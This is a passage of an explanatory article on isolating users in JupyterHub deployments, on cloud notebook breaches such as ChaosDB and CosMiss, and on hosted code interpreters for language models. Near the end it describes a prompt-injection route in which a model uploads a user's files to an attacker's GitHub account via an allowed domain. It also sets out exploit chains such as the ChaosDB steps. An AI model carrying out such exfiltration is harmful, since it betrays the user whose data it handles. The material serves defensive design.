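DockerSpawner runs each single-user server in its own container. According to *JOVIAL* (Araya, Osorio and colleagues, 2018), the Chilean Virtual Observatory wanted astronomers to work next to the data because their files had grown too large for personal computers. It chose containers for its notebook service because running arbitrary code directly on the host would have put the data centre and other users at risk.

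The team considered virtual machines but preferred containers, which run programs at close to normal speed and which they judged "fairly secure". Limits on memory and processor time also stop one user from taking up the whole machine. Each user has the same user name and ID number inside their container as elsewhere in the data centre, and can open their home folder there.

A user who becomes root inside such a container can change anything in it, including the files in that home folder, but does not automatically become root on the host. The user can escape only by exploiting a careless setting or a flaw in the operating-system kernel, which all the containers share. In the observatory's design, an escape would be serious because the host mounts users' files before passing them to the containers. Some hosted code interpreters use a stronger barrier, such as gVisor or a micro virtual machine.

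The observatory runs its containers on four machines with Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over a cluster. Kubernetes groups the containers into pods, each with its own network address, and a JupyterHub user's server normally gets its own pod. The pods share a network and a control interface, so the administrator has to restrict access to both, as well as separate users' files and processes.

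The *Security* section of Zero to JupyterHub, the guide to a standard installation on Kubernetes, warns that a user who can give commands to the Kubernetes control interface may be able to gain further privileges, read other people's content or mine cryptocurrency at the organisation's expense. User pods therefore don't get credentials for the interface by default. The installation also comes with rules on what each component may do. If an administrator turns this kind of access control off for the cluster, every pod has the equivalent of root on every machine in the cluster.

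Cloud metadata services are another danger. Most cloud providers let a machine look up information about itself at a fixed address, 169.254.169.254, and the responses can include secrets that let an attacker take over the cluster and the organisation's cloud resources. An attacker in a pod that can reach this address might, like the Marimo intruder of September 2026, obtain cloud credentials without escaping the pod, even if nobody deliberately put any in it.

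Zero to JupyterHub blocks the address in two ways, although one is enough:

- A network policy lists the connections that a pod may make, and the metadata address is not on the list.
- A small helper container with elevated privileges runs in each user's pod and sets a firewall rule against the address.

The developers recommend the network policy where the cluster can enforce it. Its advantage is that enforcement happens outside the user's container. The firewall rule belongs to the pod's own network, so it protects the address only while the user lacks permission to change that network's settings. Users' ability to change such settings was one reason isolation failed in Microsoft's Cosmos DB notebooks in 2021.

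Kubernetes enforces network policies only if the cluster has a network policy controller, and many clusters don't. Without one, the policies still appear when an administrator lists them, but they don't block any connections. The only convincing check is to try a forbidden connection from a user's pod.

If a controller is running, the default rules let only the hub and proxy connect to user pods, because only they have the required label, according to a reply in *Restrict singleuser pods from accessing each other (network policy configuration)*. Since version 2.0 of the installation package, the rules also stop user pods from opening connections to private network addresses, where an organisation may keep internal databases. Earlier versions let user pods connect to anything. The current rules still allow connections to public addresses, so code in a pod can send the user's data to a server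 on the internet.

### Why a supercomputer centre refused to run the hub as root

Supercomputer users normally log in to a shared login node and submit their programs as batch jobs, which a scheduler starts when compute nodes are free. JupyterHub can use BatchSpawner to submit each user's Jupyter server as one of these jobs, with access to all the data and software the user normally has. This setup relies on the supercomputer's existing accounts and file permissions to keep users apart.

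The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) decided against using JupyterHub. The hub would have needed access to users' home folders and, in the deployment the centre considered, would have run as root on a login node with thousands of accounts, so a flaw in it would have put every account at risk. Thomas, Kandes and colleagues (2025), in *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks*, call this a significant security risk and report that the centre's policies did not allow it.

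Refusing the hub didn't stop people from using notebooks. They started them from the command line, often on the login nodes, and connected over unencrypted HTTP. Anyone listening on the network could steal a notebook's address and password, and the centre regarded a notebook as a back door into its owner's account. It asked users to set up encryption certificates or send the traffic through an SSH tunnel. But browsers did not trust certificates that users made themselves, and firewalls cut off idle tunnels after a minute or two. Thomas and colleagues found that people asked to do anything complicated would stick with the easy, insecure method they had always used.

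So the centre built Satellite, a proxy that makes the secure way easy. It has been in use since autumn 2020:

1. On the login node, the user runs a script that asks Satellite for a token. Satellite returns one along with a new web address, made from random words.
2. The script submits a batch job under the user's own account and prints the address.
3. When the job starts on a compute node, it launches the notebook server and sends Satellite the token and the server's port number.
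4. Satellite connects the web address to that port. It removes the connection after a set time, which can't exceed the time limit for batch jobs.

Satellite accepts token requests only from the supercomputer's internal network, and forwards traffic only to machines on that network. Users submit their own jobs, so Satellite doesn't need to start processes under their accounts, as a hub that runs as root does. An attacker who took over Satellite could probably spy on notebook traffic and misuse it, but that alone would not give them root access to the login node.

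Traffic between Satellite and the notebooks is unencrypted. Thomas and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, since users' home folders already travel unencrypted over the same internal network. The comparison is fair, but an intruder on that network could read both the notebook traffic and the files.

*MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2017) explains why MIT Lincoln Laboratory also avoided JupyterHub on its supercomputer. The laboratory already had a web portal that could act as any logged-in user. Adding JupyterHub would have meant examining and monitoring a second program with that power, so the team made the existing portal start notebooks as batch jobs.

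Users of a supercomputer can usually connect to any port on its internal network. To stop them from connecting to each other's notebooks, the laboratory uses a firewall that looks up who owns the processes at both ends of a connection. It allows the connection if the owners match, or if the person connecting belongs to the main group of the process at the other end. This protects a notebook even if its owner has turned off the password. Using the portal raised the notebook page's load time from about 3.4 to 4.5 seconds, which users considered acceptable.

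The table compares these arrangements. In each case, what root can reach also depends on the local configuration.

| Where the server runs | What users share | What a user who gains root can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unix account on one machine | The machine, its operating-system kernel and its network ports | Everyone's files and processes, and the hub if it runs there |
| Docker container | The host's operating-system kernel, and any folder mounted in several containers | That container and its mounted folders; the host and the other containers after an escape |
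| Kubernetes pod | The operating-system kernel of one machine, the cluster's network and its control interface | That pod and its mounted folders; other pods on the machine after an escape; the cluster if the pod has powerful credentials |
| Batch job | The file system and internal network, and sometimes the compute node | Other jobs on the node, and usually the files of any user whose account root can assume |

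### Listening to another user's kernel

On a single machine, separate accounts don't fully protect the traffic between a server and its kernels. JupyterHub doesn't encrypt its internal connections by default. The `internal_ssl` setting encrypts connections between the proxy, the hub and the single-user servers, but not the ZeroMQ sockets that link a server to its kernels.

According to JupyterHub's developers, other users on the machine can't send commands to those kernels, but they can read the messages, because the HMAC doesn't encrypt them. Alice might see Bob's database password if he typed it in a cell, or the patient records his query returned.

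Shared deployments can keep users from connecting to each other's kernels by setting `KernelManager.transport` to `ipc` (inter-process communication). The server and kernel then communicate through socket files instead of network ports. The operating system applies ordinary file permissions to these files, so only their owner and root can connect.

Servers in separate containers or pods normally have their own internal networks, so this kind of eavesdropping is mainly a problem on machines with several accounts. Giving each user a separate web address would not prevent it, because the messages don't pass through a browser.

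### One web address for everybody

By default, Alice's server is at `https://hub.example.org/user/alice` and Bob's is at `https://hub.example.org/user/bob`. Only the path differs, so both servers and the hub have the same origin, and the browser doesn't keep their pages apart.

Min RK describes how one user could exploit this. Alice creates a malicious page on her own server and sends Bob a link. If Bob clicks it while logged in to his server, the script on Alice's page sends requests to his server from his browser, with his cookies, and can use his kernels to run code. Running Bob's server in a container or on another continent doesn't prevent this, since the proxy delivers these requests just as it delivers his own. Sharing an address doesn't let Alice attack Bob's server unless he clicks the link.

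JupyterHub tries to stop this by normally showing a single-user server's pages only to its owner, so Bob should be refused when he opens Alice's link. Before version 5.0, Alice could get around that check by including a login token in the link, which logged Bob in to her server when he clicked. Version 5.0, released in May 2024, turned off such logins by default, according to JupyterHub's *Changelog*.

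The same version added a feature that lets users share their servers with one another if an administrator enables it. Once Alice shares her server with Bob, he can open her pages, so the owner check no longer protects him. The developers consider sharing unsuitable for untrusted users who all use the same web address.

The MIT portal also puts users' notebooks under a single address. Its firewall, like the owner check in JupyterHub, normally stops Bob from opening a page from Alice's process. But the portal lets users give others access to their web applications, and a malicious application that Bob opened would have the same origin as his notebook, so strong separation between processes would not protect him.

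The better solution is to give each user a subdomain, such as `https://alice.hub.example.org`. Alice's pages then have a different origin from Bob's, so the browser keeps them apart. The browser does this for every page, whereas a hub that uses one domain for all users needs a separate defence against each kind of attack. JupyterHub's developers call subdomains "the only way to reliably isolate user servers from each other", and make no guarantees without them.

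As of JupyterHub 4.1.5, Min RK knew of no way for users to attack each other on a carefully locked hub with a single address, but he would be surprised if determined attackers couldn't find a way.

To use subdomains, an organisation has to direct the subdomain for every possible username to the hub, with a wildcard entry in the domain name system, and usually needs an encryption certificate that covers them all. Many institutions can't get these for their domains. SDSC did get them for Satellite, which gives every notebook its own subdomain. Thomas and colleagues recommend a domain that is clearly labelled as user content and preferably unrelated to the institution's own, so that fraudsters can't easily use a notebook to imitate an official page. SDSC's own example ends in `comet-user-content.sdsc.edu`, which is labelled as user content but is still part of the institution's domain.

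### Locking the server but not the kernel

An administrator who can't provide subdomains has to rely on the owner check, and the program that carries it out is Alice's own server. If Alice can modify that program, she can make it show her pages to anyone. She must therefore not be able to:

- install packages in the Python environment that runs her server;
- put her own program where the system will find it before the real server program;
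- change environment variables that determine which programs or Python packages the server loads;
- change the server's configuration, including the files in her own `~/.jupyter` folder;
- choose any container image she likes for her server.

The setting `Spawner.disable_user_config` makes the server ignore configuration files that belong to the user. The developers suggest keeping packages in an environment that root owns and users can't write to. The choice of images also needs to be limited, because the image contains the server program and a user who could choose any image could pick one with every protection removed.

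The kernel can run in a different Python environment from the server, and Alice may install whatever she wants there. A package in that environment can make it easier for her to use rights she already has, but it doesn't affect who can open her server's pages. Users can therefore install the libraries they need without weakening the web protections, which is useful on a research hub, where people constantly want new ones.

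This rule covers only installed software, so the kernel can still reach the running server. The kernel and server normally run under the same account, so code in Alice's kernel can at least stop her server process. The locked environment makes tampering harder, but it is a poor substitute for a boundary that the browser enforces.

Extensions can also undermine it. In the same forum thread, a user asked about Jupyter Server Proxy, an extension that serves other web applications through the notebook server. Alice could write her own application and run it from an environment she controls, without touching the locked one. Min RK agreed that an administrator who allows this lets users serve whatever they like. An administrator can restrict the extension, but that reduces the flexibility people install it for.

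JupyterHub also uses cross-site request forgery (XSRF) tokens. The hub and each user's server have their own token, which they store in a cookie for their own path. A request that changes something must repeat the token, so a page from Alice's server needs Bob's token to act on his server. However, not every request needs one, and on a shared origin Alice's page may be able to get Bob's token, for example by opening one of his pages in a pop-up window and reading the contents.

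By default, single-user servers prevent their pages from being embedded in other pages. They allow pop-ups because blocking them would break the menu command for opening something in a new tab and the link to JupyterHub's control panel. An administrator can choose to block pop-ups anyway.

### Cookie tossing and the XSRF bypass

In March 2024, JupyterHub's developers disclosed CVE-2024-28233, a vulnerability that let attackers use cookies to bypass the separation between web pages. Browsers restrict cookies less strictly than scripts. In a technique security researchers call cookie tossing, a page on `notes.example.org` sets a cookie that the browser also sends to `hub.example.org`, and the hub has no way to determine where the cookie came from.

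Suppose Alice controls the page on `notes.example.org`. She has put a malicious script on her own Jupyter server, where the owner check should keep it from harming anyone else. She then gets Bob to visit her page, which sets her login cookie in his browser. Her Jupyter server now treats Bob as its owner and serves him the script. The script runs on the hub's origin, where Bob is still logged in to his own server.

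According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1480* (2026), such an attack could give full access to the victim's server. The attacker could copy all its files, create a login token for later use or install an extension as a back door. *CVE-2024-28233* (2024), an entry in the flaw database of the software development company GitLab, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. The flaw affected hubs with a single origin and those with user-controlled applications on neighbouring subdomains.

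For the complete fix, administrators had to install version 4.1, give each user a subdomain and turn on domain-locked cookies, which the browser accepts only from the exact host that will receive them. Cookies are a partial exception to the JupyterHub developers' statement that per-user domains avoid all the problems of a shared origin. Alice's and Bob's subdomains share a parent domain, so unless the cookies are locked, Alice's server might set a cookie that the browser sends to Bob's.

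Cookies with the `__Host-` prefix are off by default, and they don't suit a hub where all users share one domain. The browser requires such a cookie to cover the whole host instead of one path, so it would send Bob's JupyterHub cookies to any user's server he visited.

Version 4.1 also changed the XSRF checks and introduced a new flaw, CVE-2026-40864. Browsers send each request with a header describing its type. One type, `no-cors`, lets a page send a simple request to another site without reading the reply. JupyterHub wrongly treated `no-cors` requests as coming from its own site and skipped the check, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-40864* (2026). The flaw remained through version 5.4.4, about two years later.

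The flaw affected only web forms, not the interface that programs use to control the hub, which limited the damage. An attacker could make a visitor's browser start the visitor's server, but couldn't get into that server. An attacker who was also a hub user with permission to share could make the visitor's browser accept access to the attacker's server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40864* (2026) rates the flaw at 5.4.

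That score may be too low for a hub that serves all users from one domain. Once Bob has unknowingly accepted access to Alice's server, the owner check no longer stops him from opening her pages. Alice still has to get him to open one and then get past the XSRF tokens on his server. With per-user subdomains, Bob's browser would stop her page from reading his.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 5.4.5 on 28 April 2026. That release broke something else, so they published 5.4.6 a week later, the same day they published the details of the flaw. Anyone who couldn't update could set up a proxy in front of the hub to discard `no-cors` requests.

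The JupyterHub changelog lists several other security fixes from 2026. In March, the developers fixed an open redirect. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Jupyterhub package* describes it as a link that led to the real login page and then to an attacker's site. In June, they fixed a flaw that let people without an account disrupt the hub by sending extremely long usernames. Version 5.5.1, released in August, fixed a high-severity flaw in the sharing feature that affected only hubs with sharing turned on.

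## What happened when notebooks were built into a shared cloud database?

An organisation that runs JupyterHub can choose where each user's code runs and test whether one user's pod can connect to another's. Customers of a cloud provider's notebook service have to leave both to the provider. Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service with thousands of business customers, added built-in Jupyter notebooks in 2019. Security researchers found a serious flaw in them in 2021 and another in 2022.

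Microsoft's *Built-in Jupyter notebooks in Azure Cosmos DB are now available* describes the notebooks as "running inside Azure Cosmos DB". Microsoft meant them for querying data, drawing charts and training models. Each customer's notebooks had a container, and Microsoft put the customer's primary key in the container's environment variables so that code in a notebook could use the database without a separate login. Anyone with an account's primary key can read, change and delete all the data in that account.

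A customer who ran a stranger's notebook could have had their database key stolen, which is an ordinary risk of running code in a Jupyter kernel. The 2021 flaw was much worse because it gave one customer access to other customers' keys.

### ChaosDB: from one customer's notebook to other customers' keys

In August 2021, researchers at Wiz, the cloud security company, opened a notebook on their own Cosmos DB account and looked at what its code could reach. They named the result ChaosDB. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes the route:

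1. Python code and terminal commands ran under an account without administrator rights. C# code ran as root, because the process that executed it did. The researchers used C# to make themselves root in the container.
2. Firewall rules blocked three parts of the network, including the cloud metadata service. But the rules were inside the container, so root could delete them.
3. The metadata service then returned a description of the host instead of the container. The host was a Windows virtual machine that belonged to a subscription other than the researchers' own.
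4. Another internal service, WireServer, supplies Azure's virtual machines with settings and the keys to decrypt them. The researchers expected one certificate with its private key and received 25.
5. One of the certificates let them log in to Service Fabric, which manages Cosmos DB's containers much as Kubernetes would. It listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances in the region, including other customers', with an encrypted copy of each primary key. Another of the 25 certificates decrypted the keys.

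The list also contained login tokens for other customers' notebook servers and passwords for their saved notebooks. With a token, the researchers could run code in another customer's notebook.

They could also have kept their access after leaving the notebook. Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021) reports that they logged in as administrators to more than 100 internet-accessible management panels. They stopped after using only six of the 25 secrets because they were not comfortable going further.

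Running C# as root was a mistake, but the Jupyter kernel otherwise worked as designed. The researchers got beyond the container without needing a flaw in the operating-system kernel, because Microsoft's internal services treated a connection from the container as if it came from the host and gave out secrets on that basis.

Wiz argues that Microsoft should have enforced the firewall rules outside the container, where root could not remove them. That would have stopped this attack at the second step, but WireServer would still have provided access to far more secrets than one notebook's host should have needed.

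### Whom Microsoft told, and what they had to do

Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August 2021, three days after first exploiting it. The notebook feature was off by 14 August, and some of the credentials Wiz had obtained no longer worked by 16 August. Microsoft awarded Wiz $40,000 on 17 August and confirmed on 23 August that the flaw affected several thousand customers.

Turning the notebooks off did not cancel any keys someone had already copied. Microsoft couldn't change customers' primary keys itself, so on 26 August it emailed thousands of customers to ask them to create new ones, Menn (2021) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Microsoft warns thousands of cloud customers of exposed databases*. In the email, Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone but the researchers had obtained a primary key.

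Wiz reported in *ChaosDB*, its first post on the flaw, that over 30% of Cosmos DB customers were notified. Microsoft declined to give CyberScoop an exact figure for *Microsoft Azure vulnerability exposed thousands of cloud databases*.

Microsoft probably notified too few customers. According to Wiz, it emailed only those whose keys were exposed during the week or so that the researchers were working, although attackers could have used the flaw for months, possibly years. CyberScoop reports that Wiz dated the flaw back to mid-2019. A key copied in 2020 would have kept working until the customer replaced it, and Microsoft might not have emailed that customer.

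Many of the people at risk may never have opened a notebook. From February 2021, Microsoft turned the notebook feature on for every new Cosmos DB account and turned it off after three days if nobody had used it. An attacker could take the key during those three days and still use it long afterwards.

The first post urged every Cosmos DB customer to take precautions, but listed only accounts that used notebooks or were created after January 2021 as potentially at risk. Later in the year, Wiz wrote that "everyone was vulnerable by default", which is a broader claim, since the first post's at-risk group left out older accounts that had never used notebooks. But it's fair to say that customers who had notebooks without asking for them had not caused the problem by any choice they made.

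### CosMiss: a notebook server that stopped checking logins

When the notebooks came back, Cosmos DB had replaced permanent workspaces with temporary ones, according to Pulumi's *NotebookWorkspace* (2026), part of the documentation for a tool that sets up cloud services. Microsoft deleted each temporary workspace and everything in it after an hour at most, so an intruder would find less there and have less time to look.

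On 12 August 2022, Microsoft changed one of the interfaces behind the notebooks and introduced a new fault. After the change, the service no longer authenticated requests properly (Microsoft, 2022). Orca Security, another cloud security company, noticed that it could remove the login header from a request and still list the notebooks in a workspace. It could also read, overwrite and delete them. Orca named the flaw CosMiss.

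An attacker had to know the workspace's `forwardingId`, a long random identifier that Microsoft created for each session, and had to use it within the hour. Microsoft considered this very hard to do. Its reasoning holds up well against guessing. Orca identifies the format as UUIDv4, in which 122 of the 128 bits are random. Suppose that a million workspaces were open for a full hour and that an attacker could try a billion identifiers a second, both of which are generous to the attacker. The chance of finding even one workspace would be about

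$$\frac{10^{6} \times 10^{9} \times 3600}{2^{122}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-19},$$

or less than one in a billion billion.

But an attacker might not have to guess the `forwardingId`. It had become a password by accident, and Orca Security pointed out that Microsoft's documentation did not call it a secret, so users had no reason to protect it as they would Jupyter's login token. It was also part of the web address of each request, and web servers routinely log addresses. However, Orca knew of no way to get the identifier except by opening the notebook while logged in.

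This also limits what Microsoft could learn from its logs. Microsoft searched the records from 12 August to 6 October, when it finished installing the fix, and found no sign of anyone trying identifiers in bulk, but someone who had copied an identifier from a log or a screenshot would have needed only one try. A search for successful requests without a login header would have been more informative, but Microsoft doesn't mention one. Microsoft concluded that the flaw had affected no customers, and added that 99.8% of Cosmos DB customers did not use notebooks.

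Orca Security and Microsoft disagree about what an attacker could do with the identifier. Microsoft says an attacker could only read and change notebooks, not execute them or access data in the Cosmos DB account. Orca reports that it could also overwrite other files in the container, including a Python file that Jupyter loaded when the user opened the notebook page. Orca added a few lines to that file, refreshed the page and got a remote shell in the container.

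Orca's description is the better one, because an attacker who can rewrite a program that the server will soon run can in effect run code. Microsoft may be right in the narrow sense that the attacker could not tell the server to run a notebook. Neither company mentions whether the container still held the account's primary key, as it had in 2021. If it did, Orca could have read the key from its shell, and Microsoft would have been wrong about the data too.

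A ChaosDB attacker was a legitimate customer, logged in to their own notebook, so stricter logins would not have helped. Microsoft needed to stop code in the container from reaching anything valuable outside it. CosMiss let an outsider into somebody else's workspace. A perfect container would have kept the intruder in that workspace, but it would not have protected the owner's notebooks. Orca reported no way to reach other customers from one workspace, which is largely why CosMiss was much less serious than ChaosDB.

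Orca reported the flaw at the start of October 2022, and within two or three days the server again required a login token for every notebook session.

### The same database without notebooks

In October 2023, Microsoft announced that it would retire the built-in notebooks on 30 March 2024. Microsoft's *Azure Cosmos DB built-in Jupyter notebooks will be retired March 30, 2024* (2023) gives no security reason. It advises customers to use notebooks in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, or in another program. Their code would then run on a machine they chose instead of inside the database service.

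Customers could still get code to run inside Cosmos DB through Gremlin, a language for querying networks of connected records. Cosmos DB translated each Gremlin query into program code but, unlike Jupyter, restricted what that code could do. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* (July 2026) describes how researchers got around the restrictions with queries against their own database and ran commands on a gateway that served many customers.

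The gateway could use a signing key to fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. The databases at risk included those behind Microsoft's own services, such as Teams and Copilot. Microsoft blocked the attack within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025, but took until July 2026 to finish rebuilding the system so that no such key existed. Microsoft found no unauthorised access apart from the researchers' tests.

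The notebooks were only one way into a service that ran customers' code too close to its own credentials. Wiz recommends putting at least one strong barrier around anything a customer can run and keeping as little as possible inside it. The provider should assume that the customer controls everything inside the barrier. Under that assumption, Microsoft would not have relied on firewall rules in the notebook container, whether or not C# code ran as root.

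### A victim's credentials on an attacker's notebook machine

Google's managed notebook service, Vertex AI Workbench, had a different security failure between customers. One option lets a notebook machine act as a particular person, with that person's rights in Google Cloud. When the person clicks "Open JupyterLab" and gives permission, Google places their credentials in the machine's metadata. To protect the credentials, Google blocked SSH connections and custom scripts on these machines.

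Google's own startup script undid that protection. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026), an attacker could create a machine in their own project and name someone from another organisation as its user. The script normally reported the machine's status before any credentials arrived, but the attacker could make it run again after the victim clicked and send its report, with the victim's access token, to a server the attacker chose.

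The victim opened the notebook on a machine whose settings a stranger controlled. The attack didn't require code to escape from a container, and the login worked as Google intended. A Jupyter user who starts a server on their own laptop doesn't face this problem, because they own both the machine and the account.

Tenable, a security company, reported the flaw on 23 November 2025, and Google accepted it on 3 December and rated it high severity. Nine days later, Google moved the option from preview to general availability, according to the release notes in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Workbench* (2026). At the end of January, Google told Tenable it was still working on a solution. Google confirmed the fix on 17 February 2026. It now prevents customers from changing where the script sends its report, and has removed the script from new machines.

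Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, complained to Menn in 2021 that no public catalogue covered flaws in cloud services, so customers never heard of many of them. Google did give this flaw a CVE number. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2244* (2026) lists the service as vulnerable from 21 July 2025 to 30 January 2026, with no known exploitation and no action required from users.

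## What do hosted code interpreters keep from Jupyter, and what do they change?

Microsoft built notebooks into Cosmos DB for people who wanted to write code next to their data. Hosted code interpreters also run code for customers on a provider's machines, but a language model writes it. The company that provides the model usually provides the interpreter too, and a developer can add the interpreter to an application with a few lines of settings.

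### One request, from question to chart

Suppose a shop owner uploads `sales.csv` to an application and asks for a chart of monthly sales. The application uses OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to its models. Based on OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the developer guide to the tool, the request could go like this:

1. The application sends OpenAI the question and the file, with a setting that makes the interpreter available. OpenAI copies the file into a container, either a new one or one that the same conversation has already used.
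2. The model produces a few lines of Python that load the file and print its column names. So far the code is only text, marked as a call to the interpreter.
3. OpenAI runs the code in the container and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model uses the column names to write code that adds up each month's sales and draws a chart. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and can rewrite the code until it works.
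5. The code saves the chart as an image file in the container. The model writes its answer, and OpenAI attaches the file's ID, which the application uses to download the chart.

A Jupyter cell takes a similar path, except that a person reads any error and decides what to run next. With a hosted interpreter, the model can go through several rounds of code and errors before the user gets an answer.

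Anthropic's Claude models do the same job with a file editor and a shell. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude writes a Python script to a file and runs it with a Bash command. Each command gets an empty output folder. Anthropic returns only the files that the command leaves at the top level of that folder, so a chart saved anywhere else stays in the container.

Google's Gemini models return their text, the code and its result as separate parts of one response. Google Cloud's *Code execution* recommends the hosted tool over function calling, where the model only outputs a function call and the developer's own program runs the function. The hosted tool is simpler because everything happens within a single request, but the developer therefore can't stop the code before it runs.

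### Which interpreters contain a Jupyter kernel?

E2B, which rents out sandboxes for model-written code, built its code interpreter on the Jupyter server and uses Jupyter's kernel messages. An early version called its command for running code `execCell`. If an application sets `x = 1` in one call, the next call can use `x`. According to *E2B Code Sandbox*, Datalayer's guide to a tool that connects models to Jupyter, E2B's code interpreter template still includes a Jupyter kernel.

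Tencent, a Chinese technology company, offers a sandbox that works with E2B's programming library. Tencent Cloud's *代码运行* ("Running code") describes a Jupyter server inside the sandbox. Each programming language has its own default context, and code in the same context shares variables.

A Jupyter kernel gives these companies ready-made ways to return charts, tables and error messages. They have little use for notebook signatures, because the application sends code straight to the kernel and nobody has to open a notebook file.

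OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company taught its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, to use a Python tool that runs code "in a stateful Jupyter notebook environment". Access to tools improved the models' scores. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller model's accuracy at its lowest reasoning setting rose from 42.1% to 61.2%.

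But the Python tool that OpenAI published with the models is stateless, according to *gpt-oss*, the models' public code repository, so it does not keep variables between runs. A model that loaded a table in one call and tried to use it in the next would get an error. OpenAI therefore describes this tool to the model differently from the stateful version.

The published tool runs in what OpenAI calls a "permissive Docker container". OpenAI warns that this could cause problems if a prompt injection reaches the model, and advises developers to add their own restrictions. SGLang, a program for running models, runs the same tool in a Docker sandbox by default, but has a setting that runs the model's code directly on the host, where it has much the same freedom as a Jupyter kernel on a laptop.

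OpenAI's hosted interpreter keeps Python objects in memory between calls. OpenAI tells developers that its models identify this interpreter as "the python tool", the name it also uses in gpt-oss. The interpreter may well run on a Jupyter kernel, but the API guide does not mention one.

There is a similar hint about the code interpreter in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's set of services for AI agents. AWS's *Pre-installed libraries* lists `matplotlib-inline`, which displays charts in Jupyter. This isn't proof either, since installing a Python package often brings in others that nobody uses directly.

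Anthropic's documentation describes a shell in which Claude's Python scripts normally run as ordinary processes, so their variables disappear when the script ends, while the files remain. Starting with version `code_execution_20260120`, Anthropic can also keep a Python process alive between requests, but only if the developer uses a feature that lets the code call other tools. Anthropic uses the notebook term "cell" for each piece of code run in this mode, with a limit of 90 seconds per cell, but does not mention Jupyter.

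Using a kernel makes little difference to security. The ms-enclave toolkit runs model-written code in local containers, using either a Jupyter kernel or a stateless Python tool. Its guide, *Notebook Sandbox (Stateful Kernel)*, recommends the kernel for work in several steps, such as loading data once and then drawing several charts. The kernel saves the model from repeating work, but it doesn't limit what the code can do.

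### The same freedom for the opposite reason

Python in a hosted session can do roughly what it could do in a Jupyter kernel. It can read all the files in the session, start other programs and delete its own data. Providers limit how long the code runs, how much memory it uses and what it can connect to, but they don't generally check whether a line of Python looks harmful. Some privileges are also limited. For example, commands in OpenAI's hosted shell can't use `sudo`, the usual way to get root rights.

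Jupyter's developers left the kernel unrestricted because they trusted the person sending the code. Providers of hosted interpreters don't trust the code, so they run it on a disposable machine, where they can also leave Python unrestricted. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* recommends the sessions for "potentially malicious" code and gives code from a language model as its first example.

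Discarding the machine is probably better than trying to filter the code, as Microsoft did unsuccessfully with Gremlin queries in Cosmos DB. The provider then doesn't need to recognise every dangerous program in advance.

On a laptop, a notebook cell that looks like a cleanup step but deletes the user's home folder could destroy years of work. In a hosted session, the same code deletes only copies of the uploaded files and any results the user has not downloaded, so the original files are safe.

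Jupyter's trust rules apply to a document and determine which of a notebook's saved outputs may run scripts. Hosted interpreters put the security boundary around the machine instead. The provider lets all the code run and tries to keep even hostile code from reaching anything important.

A hosted interpreter can produce a web page or SVG image that contains a script. If the application displays that file in its own origin, the script may be able to act with the user's login, as a script could in JupyterLab's image viewer. The sandbox can't prevent this, because the script runs in the user's browser. Developers need to sanitise such files or display them in a separate origin.

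### What is on the provider's machine

A new hosted session normally has none of the SSH keys, cloud credentials or private documents that code could read on a personal laptop. It has the provider's software, the files the user or developer supplied, and whatever the code creates.

Those files may still be valuable. A payroll spreadsheet, for example, contains information that a thief would want, and the code must be able to read it to do its job. The main way to protect that information from hostile code is therefore to stop the code from sending it elsewhere.

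Developers can also put credentials back into a hosted interpreter. According to AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter*, a customer who sets up a custom interpreter chooses a role for it, a set of permissions in the customer's AWS account. If that role can read every file the customer stores on AWS, code that a model writes after reading a malicious web page can read them too. Sysdig advised narrowing the permissions after the Marimo intrusion, and that advice also applies here.

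OpenAI's *Shell*, the guide to its tool for running commands in hosted containers, describes how code can use a password without having access to it. The developer gives OpenAI the password and the one domain that should receive it. The code in the container gets only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`. When the code sends a request to the approved domain, a separate program replaces the placeholder with the password.

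Anyone who copied everything in the container would get a useless placeholder instead of the password, but hostile code could still use the password. If the password permits deleting records at the approved domain, the code can send a request to delete them.

OpenAI also promises that the model never sees the real password. Its example sends the placeholder to httpbin.org, a test site that returns the headers of any request it receives. To keep the promise in this case, OpenAI would also have to remove the password from the reply, and the guide does not state whether it does.

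### Which connections the code can make

OpenAI's hosted containers have no outbound network access by default. To turn it on, an administrator lists the domains the organisation allows, and the developer then names the ones a particular request needs. A request fails if it includes a domain that isn't on the administrator's list.

OpenAI advises developers to include on their list of allowed domains only sites that "attackers cannot use to receive exfiltrated data", yet one of its examples allows github.com, where anyone can open an account. An attacker could put their own GitHub login in a prompt injection and instruct the model to upload the user's files with it. The list would not stop the upload, because github.com is an approved domain.

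Anthropic's code execution tool has no internet access, and developers can't change this. The model can use only the packages that Anthropic has installed. This is inconvenient for anyone who needs an unusual library, but it also means developers can't misconfigure an allowlist of sites.

On Azure, the customer chooses whether sessions can open outbound connections. Microsoft's 2024 guide, *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps (preview)*, says this access is disabled by default. Microsoft warns that if it is enabled, untrusted code could use the session to attack other systems, for example by flooding them with traffic. Outbound access therefore creates a risk to third parties as well as a risk of data theft.

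AWS gives customers three choices in AWS's *Resource management*:

- Sandbox mode allows limited access to AWS services. The code can reach S3, AWS's file storage, for example.
- Public mode lets the code connect to the internet.
- VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's private network on AWS, including databases and internal services.

The ready-made interpreter has the most restrictive settings. VPC mode is useful for a company whose data is in a private database, but it loses part of the advantage of using somebody else's machine, because code in the session can then try to connect to services that accept only internal traffic, as code on an office laptop can.

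E2B lists internet access among its sandbox's ordinary features. A developer who moves an application from Anthropic's interpreter to E2B's might therefore give the model's code internet access without meaning to.

### Containers, gVisor and micro virtual machines

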